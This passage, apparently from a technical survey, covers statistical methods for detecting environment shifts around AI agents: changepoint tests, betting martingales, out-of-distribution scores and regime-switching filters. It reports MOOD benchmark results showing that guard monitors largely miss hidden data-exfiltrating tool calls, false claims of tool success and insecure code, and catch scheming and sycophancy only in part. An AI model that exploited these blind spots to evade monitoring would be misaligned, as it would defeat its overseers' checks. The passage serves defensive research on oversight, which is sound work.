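These methods work when a few numbers can describe a regime, but nobody can write down the probability of every prompt or screenshot an agent might receive. A two-sample test avoids this problem by directly comparing the reference data with a sliding window of the most recent inputs. It measures how surprising their difference would be if both came from the same source.

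Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting a change between two sets of images. They used standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, and altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images, for example by adding noise or removing pictures of one class. They tried each method with between 10 and 10,000 test images. The most successful approach passed both sets through a classifier already trained on the task and tested whether the distribution of its outputs, rather than of the raw pixels, had changed. One of their tests, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two curves, one for each set, that show what fraction of values lies below each point. They ran it on each output separately and divided the permitted 5% error rate by the number of outputs, so that running many tests would not produce extra false alarms.

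Compressing inputs in this way can hide a shift. Rabanser and colleagues note that someone could change the inputs without changing the classifier's outputs, and they do not offer the method as a defence against attackers. A shift can also be hidden without an attacker, for example when live customer data arrives under the same label as before.

The number of observations in the window also matters. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They measured the probability that a detector ranks a shifted and an unshifted window in the right order, which is 50% for guessing. With one widely used image model, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method reached 61% for windows of 10 images, 89% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Their own method, which counts how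 many inputs in the window exceed various levels of model confidence and compares the counts with those expected from the reference data, reached 78%, 93% and nearly 100% for the same window sizes. With a million reference images, it took about half a millisecond per decision instead of 97 seconds, because it stores ten thresholds instead of consulting the whole reference set. But an agent that takes one consequential action at a time would still have to wait a long time to collect the 100 or more observations needed for reliable detection.

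Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A monitor that applies it to every fresh window of 100 actions will raise a false alarm about once in 2,000 actions, and is almost certain to raise at least one over 100 windows. To limit false alarms to about one per 10,000 actions, the team would have to use a 1% level, which makes each test less sensitive. Overlapping windows make the false alarm rate harder to calculate because consecutive results are closely related.

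### Estimating how long the current regime has lasted

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, approach the unknown regime differently. At every step, their algorithm calculates a probability for each possible run length $r_t$, the number of observations since the last change point. A run can only grow by one or fall back to zero. Let $H$ be the chance of a change at any step, and let $\pi_t^{(r)}$ be the probability that a run of length $r$, judged by its own data, assigned to the observation that has just arrived. Then

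$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; \pi_t^{(r)}\, (1-H),$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; \pi_t^{(r)}\, H.$$

Dividing each result by the total over all run lengths turns it into a probability. A run length becomes more probable when its data predict the next observation well, so a recent change becomes likely once the latest data predict new observations better than the long history does.

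Suppose the maintenance agent had 20 permission errors in 1,000 actions, followed by 5 in the next 50. Before seeing data from a regime, the team expects a 2% error rate, about as confidently as if it had seen 50 observations. If nothing has changed, the estimated error rate is $(1+25)/(50+1050) = 2.4\%$. If a new regime began 50 actions ago, it is $(1+5)/(50+50) = 6\%$. One more error therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the recent change by about 2.5, and an action without an error reduces them by about 4%. These scores are roughly the same as CUSUM's, but the monitor estimated the 6% from the data.

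Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on measurements from an oil well, Dow Jones returns from 1972 to 1975, and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the drops in run length matched the visible jumps between layers of rock. These were illustrations, and they did not measure delays or false-alarm rates. The algorithm also needs a guess at how often changes occur. Adams and MacKay assumed one per 250 observations for the well and the stock market. If the guess is wrong, a false-alarm rate derived from it may be wrong too. The algorithm assumes that observations within each run are independent, so the locked folder would also mislead it. Its main practical advantage is that it produces a probability and an estimated date of the change, which help a person decide which recent actions to investigate.

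### Betting that nothing has changed

Conformal test martingales provide a false-alarm guarantee without a model of the old or new regime. They test whether observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations would have been equally likely. Independent observations from a stable process are exchangeable. A shift breaks exchangeability because the unusual observations bunch together at the end.

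The method first gives each observation a score $v$ for strangeness. For the maintenance agent, this could be the amount of new data on a disk since the last visit. It then converts the score into a rank among all the scores so far:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : v_i > v_n\} + u\,\#\{i : v_i = v_n\}}{n}.$$

The random number $u$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If 9 of 1,000 scores are larger than the latest one, $p_n$ is about 0.01. As long as the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

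That makes it possible to set up a fair bet in which a gambler's capital measures the evidence that something has changed. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on small p-values, so that each new p-value $p$ multiplies the capital by $1.5 - p$. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If all values are equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the capital isn't expected to grow. But if a shift keeps the p-values near 0.1, fourteen in a row turn 1 into about 111.

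Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100. Let $q$ be the probability that this ever happens although nothing has changed, and imagine that the gambler stops playing at that moment. The game is fair, so the average capital can't exceed the original 1. The games that reach 100 contribute at least $100q$ to this average. Therefore $100q \le 1$, and $q$ is at most 1%. In general,

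$$P(\text{the capital ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's work of 1939. With this bound, unlike a repeated two-sample test, the team can check the capital after every action for years, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1%.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tried this on a model that predicts wine quality, training it on white wines and then giving it red ones. The gambler divided the capital between bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and no bet, because the direction of a shift is unknown beforehand. With a threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for one prediction model and 720 for another whose score used the size of its error but not the direction. The median delay was 29 for a score that ignored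 quality and measured how far a wine's chemistry was from the nearest training example. The guarantee against false alarms holds for all these scores, but the speed of detection depends on which one is used. *Betting on Moments* (2026) makes the same point about betting strategies. A good strategy grows the capital quickly after a shift, and no strategy gains on average if there is no shift.

With this guarantee, a change takes longer to detect the later it occurs. A gambler who always bets on small p-values typically loses about 4% of the capital per observation while nothing changes. After 100 such observations only about 1% is left, so the capital must then grow ten-thousandfold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues solve this by combining the bets with CUSUM. In effect, a new gambler starts at every observation, and the monitor follows whichever has done best. With a threshold of 10,000,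 false alarms come at least 10,000 observations apart on average, which is as often as the maintenance team will tolerate. But the team no longer has the guarantee that the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%.

Exchangeability is also a strict assumption. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, note that standard martingales can raise alarms for harmless changes, such as when a hospital starts to see more young adults, for whom its model already predicts well. They propose a weighted version that tolerates such mild shifts. An agent violates exchangeability more directly, because each action influences the next observation. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) asks how much the guarantee means when the monitored learner produces the scores itself. If an agent's errors come in clusters, the 1% bound from Ville's inequality does not apply.

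### Contaminated reference data

In some of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing several hundred red wines after the change. The ranks compare each observation with all earlier ones, so the red wines gradually became part of what counted as normal. A slow monitor may never detect a shift if the evidence has not reached the threshold by then. Comparing each observation with a fixed reference set would prevent this, but the 1% limit would no longer hold exactly, because the same chance quirks in that set would affect all the p-values.

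Freezing doesn't help if the reference data were bad from the beginning. Suppose half the test machines already held customer data when the team recorded its baseline, so the baseline share of errors was 4% instead of 2%. Detecting a rise to 6% would then take about 2,030 actions instead of 344. If all the machines already held customer data, there would be no rise to detect. The team should run the direct checks from the previous section on every machine that supplies reference data.

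Statistics can also help to choose the reference period. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) developed a test that searches stored records for the most recent stretch in which the best way to act stayed the same. Unlike basic CUSUM, it covers gradual changes as well as abrupt ones. They applied it to an app that sends activity suggestions to junior doctors, who may stop responding as they get used to the messages. In some medical specialties, suggestions based on the selected stretch added an estimated 100 steps per person per day. A stable stretch may still have been unsafe, so a person has to confirm that the safety rule worked during it.

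### Results from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Researchers have tested change-point detection on such agents in environments that change while they act. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) introduced MBCD, an algorithm that trains neural networks to predict what will happen after each action and keeps a separate set of networks for each context it has met. For each stored context, a CUSUM accumulates evidence that the networks for that context predict better than the current ones. Another CUSUM covers a context the agent has never met, assuming that its predictions would differ from the current ones by the smallest amount worth detecting. When one of the sums crosses the threshold, the agent switches to the behaviour it learned for that context or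 begins to learn a new one.

The researchers tested MBCD on a simulated running robot whose joints failed, whose target speed changed, and which sometimes ran into a headwind. The sums crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change. In a harder test with changes every 25 steps, the robot earned nearly as much reward as one that was told of each change immediately. The threshold of 100 was so strict that, in theory, it would produce one false alarm in about $10^{43}$ steps. The maintenance agent's permission errors would take about 3,700 actions to reach the same threshold. MBCD was faster because a robot's sensors return many precise numbers at every step, while a permission error is a single yes or no. A team that wants faster detection may therefore gain more from a richer stream of observations than from a better algorithm.

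MBCD has two limitations. Lorden's false-alarm bound assumes that $f_0$ and $f_1$ are known, but MBCD has to learn them, so it needs a warm-up period in each new context before its alarms are reliable. It also treated the headwind as part of the original context, because the wind did not significantly change the outcomes of the robot's actions. The robot therefore used the same behaviour with and without the wind. That is reasonable for a robot that only has to run, but a safety rule about how close it may pass to people might still depend on the wind.

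Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a much poorer signal. One agent sees the colour of a target and sends a message, and a second agent uses the message to find the target. After 20,000 episodes the researchers changed either the colours or the rule for which target counts. Their monitor received only the total reward per episode. It smoothed the rewards, measured how much the smoothed values fluctuated, and compared recent fluctuations with earlier ones using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. They compared this with two simpler versions, in three runs for each kind of change:

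| Monitor | Delay in episodes (colours / target rule) | Alarms before the change (colours / target rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 262 / 251 | 8 / 11 |
| Smoothing only | 52 / 104 | 300 / 298 |
| Raw rewards | 4,178 / 18,424, with detection in one of three runs each | 0.3 / 0 |

The smoothing-only version has the shortest delays, but they are probably meaningless because it raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. If alarms came at random at that rate, the first one after the change would also take about 67 episodes on average. Before the change, the full method raised an alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of around 250 episodes is much better than chance. At 25 steps per episode, that delay is still more than 6,000 steps.

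The full method was also sensitive to its settings. Smoothing over 5 episodes instead of 8 raised the delay after the colour change to 674 episodes, and smoothing over 10 raised it to 1,100. One value of another setting prevented detection in all three runs. The researchers chose the final settings using the same colour change they report results for. A team whose agent faces an unknown shift can't tune its monitor that way, so it should expect longer delays or more false alarms.

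## Out-of-distribution scores: judging whether one situation is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how much a single input differs from the reference data. A guardrail can therefore use it before an agent's first action in a new environment, whereas the methods in the previous section need a stream of observations before they can raise an alarm.

Whether one input is unfamiliar is a separate question from whether the stream has changed. The customer file that an engineer leaves on a test machine for one afternoon may get a very high score, although it is not a shift. When the maintenance agent's permission errors become more common, each one still looks like the errors in the reference data, so scoring errors one at a time can't reveal the shift.

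### How the main scores work

Most scores come from a neural network that someone has already trained for another task, such as sorting commands into safe and dangerous. The simplest is the network's confidence. The network assigns a number $z_k$ to each class $k$ and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest probability is the confidence, and low confidence counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. If "safe" gets a value of 2 and "dangerous" gets 0, the confidence is 88%. Values of 12 and 10 would also give 88%, because only the difference matters. The energy score, which uses the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, distinguishes these two cases. But *CORE* (2026) points out that no score of this kind can detect an unfamiliar input that happens to produce a confident output.

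The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the centre of the reference data, relative to how much those data normally vary:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

$\mu$ is the average of the reference data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. If the measurements are unrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by that measurement's variance and adds the results.

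Suppose two measurements describe a test machine, both relative to the average machine: the gigabytes it writes per hour, with a variance of 4, and the number of people logged in, with a variance of 0.25. One machine writes 2 GB more than average and has 2 extra users. Another writes 4 GB more and has the usual number of users. Then

$$D^2(2,2) = \frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 17, \qquad D^2(4,0) = \frac{4^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 4.$$

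The point $(2,2)$ is nearer the centre in ordinary distance, at 2.8 compared with 4 for the other point. But its two extra users are four standard deviations from the average, while the other point's 4 extra gigabytes are only two standard deviations away. With a neural network, the coordinates are usually the activations of its last hidden layer, which are the numbers it uses to calculate its output.

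The Mahalanobis distance works poorly if the reference data form several clusters. If half the test machines score around $-10$ on some measurement and the other half around $+10$, a machine at 0 is at the centre and gets a distance of zero, although no reference machine is near it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by using the distance to the $k$-th closest reference example, which here is about 10. Choosing $k$ greater than 1 prevents a single odd reference example from making everything near it look normal.

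Perplexity applies to text. A language model reads a sequence of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. The perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 1%, it is 100.

Ensemble disagreement requires several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They should agree on inputs like those in the training data, but may disagree on others. However, more training data makes the models more alike, and with unlimited data they would agree everywhere, even on unfamiliar inputs.

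### Setting a threshold

Designers usually set the threshold for flagging an input by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. If the two measurements in the example follow normal distributions, a familiar machine's squared distance exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore requires a threshold of $-2\ln 0.01 \approx 9.2$. With this threshold, the detector flags the machine at $(2,2)$ but not the one at $(4,0)$.

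Real scores rarely follow such a simple formula, so a team can calibrate them on reference examples that it did not use to build the detector. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard calculation. If $s$ is the new score and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the calibration scores, then

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge s\} + 1}{n+1}.$$

With 999 calibration scores, of which 4 are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.005. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, flagging everything with $p \le 0.01$ produces false positives at most 1% of the time. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a team with only 50 calibration examples could never flag anything at this threshold. The 1% limit on false positives also holds for a useless detector that assigns scores at random, which would flag 1% of familiar and unfamiliar inputs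 alike.

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will produce about 20 false positives a day. If two actions are truly unusual and the detector flags both, 20 of the 22 flags are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the proportion of flags that are false. It sorts a batch of $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues set the limit $\alpha$ to 20% on a dataset of space-shuttle readings. They caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the readings they flagged were false positives. But flagging just two actions among 2,000 at the same limit requires both to have p-values of 0.0002 or less, which takes at least 4,999 calibration examples. An agent that needs a decision before each action also can't wait for a full batch, and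 the sequential versions of the procedure catch fewer anomalies.

### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of OOD scores for language-model safety. Its benchmark, MOOD, measures whether these scores help a guard model (a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe) catch failures that were absent from its training data.

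Existing guard models have been trained on such large safety datasets that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. If researchers did find several, developers would probably train the next models on them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that excluded certain known failures. The underlying language models' original training data may still have included descriptions of those failures, but the models had not been trained on safety examples to classify them.

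The researchers then tested seven kinds of excluded failure. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations, and measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations above the threshold. To combine the two kinds of score, they calculated

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

with the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They used no unfamiliar data to choose $\lambda$, since that would have spoiled the test. With Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, the results were:

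| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools (for example, claiming that a failed tool call succeeded) | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls (for example, secretly emailing out a user's data) | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
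| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy (flattery in place of truth) | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling (steering users into harmful choices) | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Average recall, the headline result, rose from 39% to 45%. But this average includes the familiar failures, which the guard model already caught 91% of the time. For the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure alone, recall rose from 31% to 39% with both detectors. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, because the five gave nearly the same scores.

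Feng and colleagues also report that in the Qwen2.5 family, OOD detection helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors reached 36.7% recall, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone reached 36.0%. In the Gemma 2 family, the smallest model with both detectors reached 34.8%, while the largest guard model alone, about 13 times its size, reached 40.4%. Adding both detectors to that largest model raised its recall by less than half a point. The researchers suspect that they trained that model with unsuitable settings, so the evidence on scale is mixed.

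#### What the detectors missed

The misses are concentrated in the failures that matter most for agents that use tools. With both detectors, recall was 0.7% for missing tools and 0.6% for insecure code. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would have caught slightly more of them. For these failures, a low score is practically no evidence that a conversation is safe.

Perplexity fails here because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, and a secret tool call accounts for 5 of them, each with a probability of 0.1%. If every other token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity rises only from 2 to 2.13. Flattery is easier to detect because it makes many words unusual.

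The Mahalanobis distance may miss a new kind of failure if the guard model's activations for it are very close to those for an ordinary safe conversation. This can happen because a network can discard any distinction that its training did not require. The guard model's activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and the detector helped most with failures far from this line. Average recall also depended on the choice of activations. It was 44.8% with last-token activations and 39.3% with activations averaged over all tokens.

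More varied training data helped with some failures. Training the guard model on the other six kinds as well raised its recall for scheming from 37% to 82%, but its recall for insecure code reached only 1.9%.

#### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false positives on unfamiliar but safe inputs, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. The 1% false-positive rate therefore applied only to conversations like those used to set the threshold. A company using the Mahalanobis detector for its assistant in Kenya would have had to review or block almost every Swahili conversation.

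The researchers reduced the problem fairly easily by adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. The detector then flagged 7.6% of the other Swahili conversations, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. But someone first had to confirm that the added conversations were safe, because adding flagged inputs automatically could contaminate the reference data.

### From "unfamiliar" to "unsafe"

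A guardrail that blocks every unfamiliar situation and allows the rest relies on three premises:

1. The detector flags the situations that differ from the reference data, and only those.
2. The safety rule works in situations that resemble the reference data.
3. The safety rule fails in situations that differ from the reference data.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should look for inputs on which a particular model makes mistakes, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. To test how many mistakes a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch, they paired two image classifiers with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and simulated the detector using the known labels. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes in most cases,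 because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed even more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 55.2% of strongly brightened ones. Given 10,000 of each, it would make 630 mistakes on the ordinary images and 4,480 on the brightened ones. A detector that rejected every brightened image and no ordinary ones would catch the 4,480 mistakes but miss the other 630, and it would also reject 5,520 correct answers. The classifier was right on 80.4% of moderately brightened images, and there is no obvious point at which an image becomes bright enough to count as unfamiliar.

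The maintenance agent has both problems. Enormous video files are unfamiliar but safe to delete, while live customer data under the usual folder names may look familiar. Guérin and colleagues suggest removing from the reference data any examples that the model got wrong. This raised one monitor's average recall of mistakes from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. The maintenance team could likewise exclude deletions that later turned out to be wrong.

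#### Does the detector recognise unfamiliar inputs at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) challenges the premise that Guérin and colleagues granted. Confidence measures whether a model is unsure which of its known labels applies, and distance between activations measures whether an input produces unusual activations. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than an image of an aeroplane, cat or truck only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

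This also happened in larger models. Across 14 image models, confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they accepted over 92% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and over 95% from a second. Flagging 5% of examples at random would accept the other 95%. Some of these errors may be harmless, because the second dataset has the same task and the model may well answer its examples correctly.

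One remedy is to train a network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but did not flag hamsters or mice. Larger models did better, but even the largest they tested produced overlapping activations for some familiar and unfamiliar images.

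A model of how common each input is in the reference data also falls short. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}.$$

Reference data can help estimate how common $x$ normally is, but not how common it will be in an unfamiliar environment.

#### Limits that more data cannot remove

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They call detection learnable if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

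$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_h R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every combination $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given collection. Here $S$ contains $n$ familiar examples, $R_D$ is the average error, and the infimum is the lowest error that any available detector $h$ could achieve. In words, enough reference data must bring the algorithm as close as desired to the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be.

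This is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose half of all familiar disks are indistinguishable from unfamiliar ones, and a share $\alpha$ of the disks the agent will meet is unfamiliar. Flagging the lookalikes causes errors at a rate of $(1-\alpha)/2$, and accepting them causes errors at a rate of $\alpha$, so accepting is better only if $\alpha$ is below one third. Familiar disks contain no information about $\alpha$, so collecting more of them would not help. The maintenance agent could face this problem, because a disposable copy of a customer's file can be byte-for-byte identical to the only surviving original. No score calculated from the file can distinguish the two, although a check for backups can.

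Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is not always learnable, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be familiar or unfamiliar. But they also proved that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. A detector can then safely accept any input within $\tau$ of a reference example, which is essentially a nearest-neighbour rule.

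These theorems concern detectors that must work across a broad range of environments, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail in a particular environment. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for detectors that only have to rank inputs by familiarity, so choosing a better threshold does not solve the problem.

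#### Novelty as a second signal

Defenders of OOD scores can accept all this and make the weaker claim that unfamiliarity is a reason to look more closely. Feng and colleagues propose flagging a conversation if it seems either unsafe or unlike the training data, because a guard model is more likely to be wrong on cases that do not resemble its training examples. For this to help, the safety score and the OOD score only need to make partly different mistakes.

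MOOD supports this weaker claim. Recall on unfamiliar failures rose by about eight percentage points at the same false-positive rate on familiar conversations, which suggests the OOD scores contain useful information. But the benefit depends on the model and the data. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a confidence score and found that the combination outperformed both individual scores on some sets of images but was no better than either on others.

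The value of a second signal also depends on what the agent does after a flag. If the maintenance agent asks a person about a few unusual disks each week, a wrong flag takes a minute or two of that person's time. If it stops work on every unusual disk, a new type of harmless file could halt it across the fleet. Dario and colleagues add that a detector based on a model's activations can't show whether the input is unusual or the model has misread an ordinary one. The person who receives the flag therefore needs to see the input as well as the score.

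### Accumulating scores over time

Scores that are too weak to justify action individually can still reveal a shift together. Suppose a detector flags 1% of inputs in the old regime and 5% in the new one. A single flag could easily be a false positive, but a CUSUM over the flags, set for one false alarm per 10,000 inputs, would detect the change after about 223 inputs on average, by Lorden's formula from the previous section. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a CUSUM to the full history of its own detector's scores for agents that learn by trial and error, because leading detectors failed when disturbances at successive steps were related.

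Betting methods can also accumulate scores. A fixed reference set prevents the contamination seen in the wine experiments, but its chance quirks can cause false alarms. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a method that puts a tax on every bet to cover this risk. A bet gains on average only if the new scores' average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from one half by more than

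$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference scores and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the set is unrepresentative. With 1,000 reference scores and $\delta = 5\%$, $\epsilon$ is 0.043. A shift that moves the average rank from 0.50 to 0.53 would go undetected however long the monitor ran, while 10,000 reference scores would make it detectable. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proposes an alternative to the tax, which is to calculate exactly how likely each rank is, given the ranks so far.

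Liu and colleagues also divide the starting capital among gamblers who begin at different times, so one of them always starts soon after the shift. Unlike with CUSUM, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays limited. But later shifts take longer to detect, because gamblers who start later have smaller shares of the capital. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this growth. In their experiments, when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier betting methods.

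A monitor that accumulates evidence can miss some changes that a single score could reveal. In the betting example from the previous section, even the most extreme p-value multiplies the gambler's capital by only 1.5, so a customer file that appears for one afternoon would hardly affect a monitor with a threshold of 100. A threshold on the individual score could flag that file before the agent deleted it. Opposite changes can also cancel out. If a migration makes half the disks look more typical than before and the other half less typical, the average rank may stay at one half, in which case a gambler who bets on the average gains nothing.

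Accumulated scores can also mislead a monitor, just as repeated errors from one locked folder can. *The Premise Is the Problem* describes how an error in one score carries over to others based on overlapping data. For example, one strange log file in the maintenance agent's working memory could raise the perplexity at each of the next fifty steps.

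## Hidden regimes: switching models from finance

Some environments switch between a few recurring regimes. Stock markets have calm and turbulent periods, and the maintenance agent's test machines might hold customer data at the end of every quarter and none in between. If a team knows what each regime looks like, its monitor can estimate which one the agent is in, and so recognise a return to normal as well as a departure from it.

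Economists have used such models since Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989) described US economic output as switching between growth and decline regimes. Nobody observes the regime directly, but each regime has its own distribution of observations, so the observations are evidence about the regime. The regime follows a Markov chain, which means that the chance of each regime in the next period depends only on the current one (Song and Woźniak, *Markov Switching*, 2020). Hamilton estimated the model from output figures and suggested that its switches could serve as an objective definition of a recession. In the simplest version, a hidden Markov model, each observation depends only on the current regime.

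### Prediction and update

Let $\pi_{t-1}$ be the probability, given all data up to yesterday, that the market was turbulent yesterday. Let $a$ be the chance that a turbulent market stays turbulent for another day, and $b$ the chance that a calm one becomes turbulent. Before today's data arrive, the probability of turbulence today is

$$\xi_t = a\,\pi_{t-1} + b\,(1-\pi_{t-1}).$$

This is the prediction step. The update step then applies Bayes' rule to today's observation $y_t$:

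$$\pi_t = \frac{\xi_t\, f_1(y_t)}{\xi_t\, f_1(y_t) + (1-\xi_t)\, f_0(y_t)},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probability densities of the observation in the turbulent and calm regimes. The result becomes the starting point for tomorrow, so the monitor needs to store only one number.

Suppose daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1% in the calm regime and 3% in the turbulent one. A turbulent day has a 95% chance of being followed by another, a calm day has a 2% chance of being followed by a turbulent one, and yesterday had a 1% chance of being turbulent. The predicted probability that today is turbulent is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99$, or 2.9%.

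If the market then falls by 4%, the probability jumps to about 92%. Such a fall is four standard deviations from the average in the calm regime but only one and a third in the turbulent one, so it is about 400 times as likely under turbulence. A fall of 2% is only twice as likely under turbulence, so it raises the probability to just 5.6%. The probability would rise above one half only after five such falls in a row.

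The filter can also reverse quickly. If the price does not move on the day after the 4% fall, the probability drops from 92% to 71%, and a second day without movement lowers it to about 42%. A guardrail that tightened its rules whenever the probability exceeded 50% would tighten them and then relax them within three days.

### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

All of these are filtered probabilities, which use only the data available at the time. A smoothed probability also uses later data. Suppose the 2% fall comes on Monday and the 4% fall on Tuesday. On Monday evening, the filtered probability that Monday was turbulent is 5.6%. On Tuesday evening, the smoothed probability for Monday is about 72%, because turbulence tends to last and Tuesday was almost certainly turbulent.

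The smoothed figure is the better estimate of what happened on Monday, and it is useful for deciding which of an agent's past actions to review. But it makes the monitor look faster than it is. A chart of smoothed probabilities would show turbulence as likely on Monday, even though a guardrail relying on the monitor would have done nothing that day.

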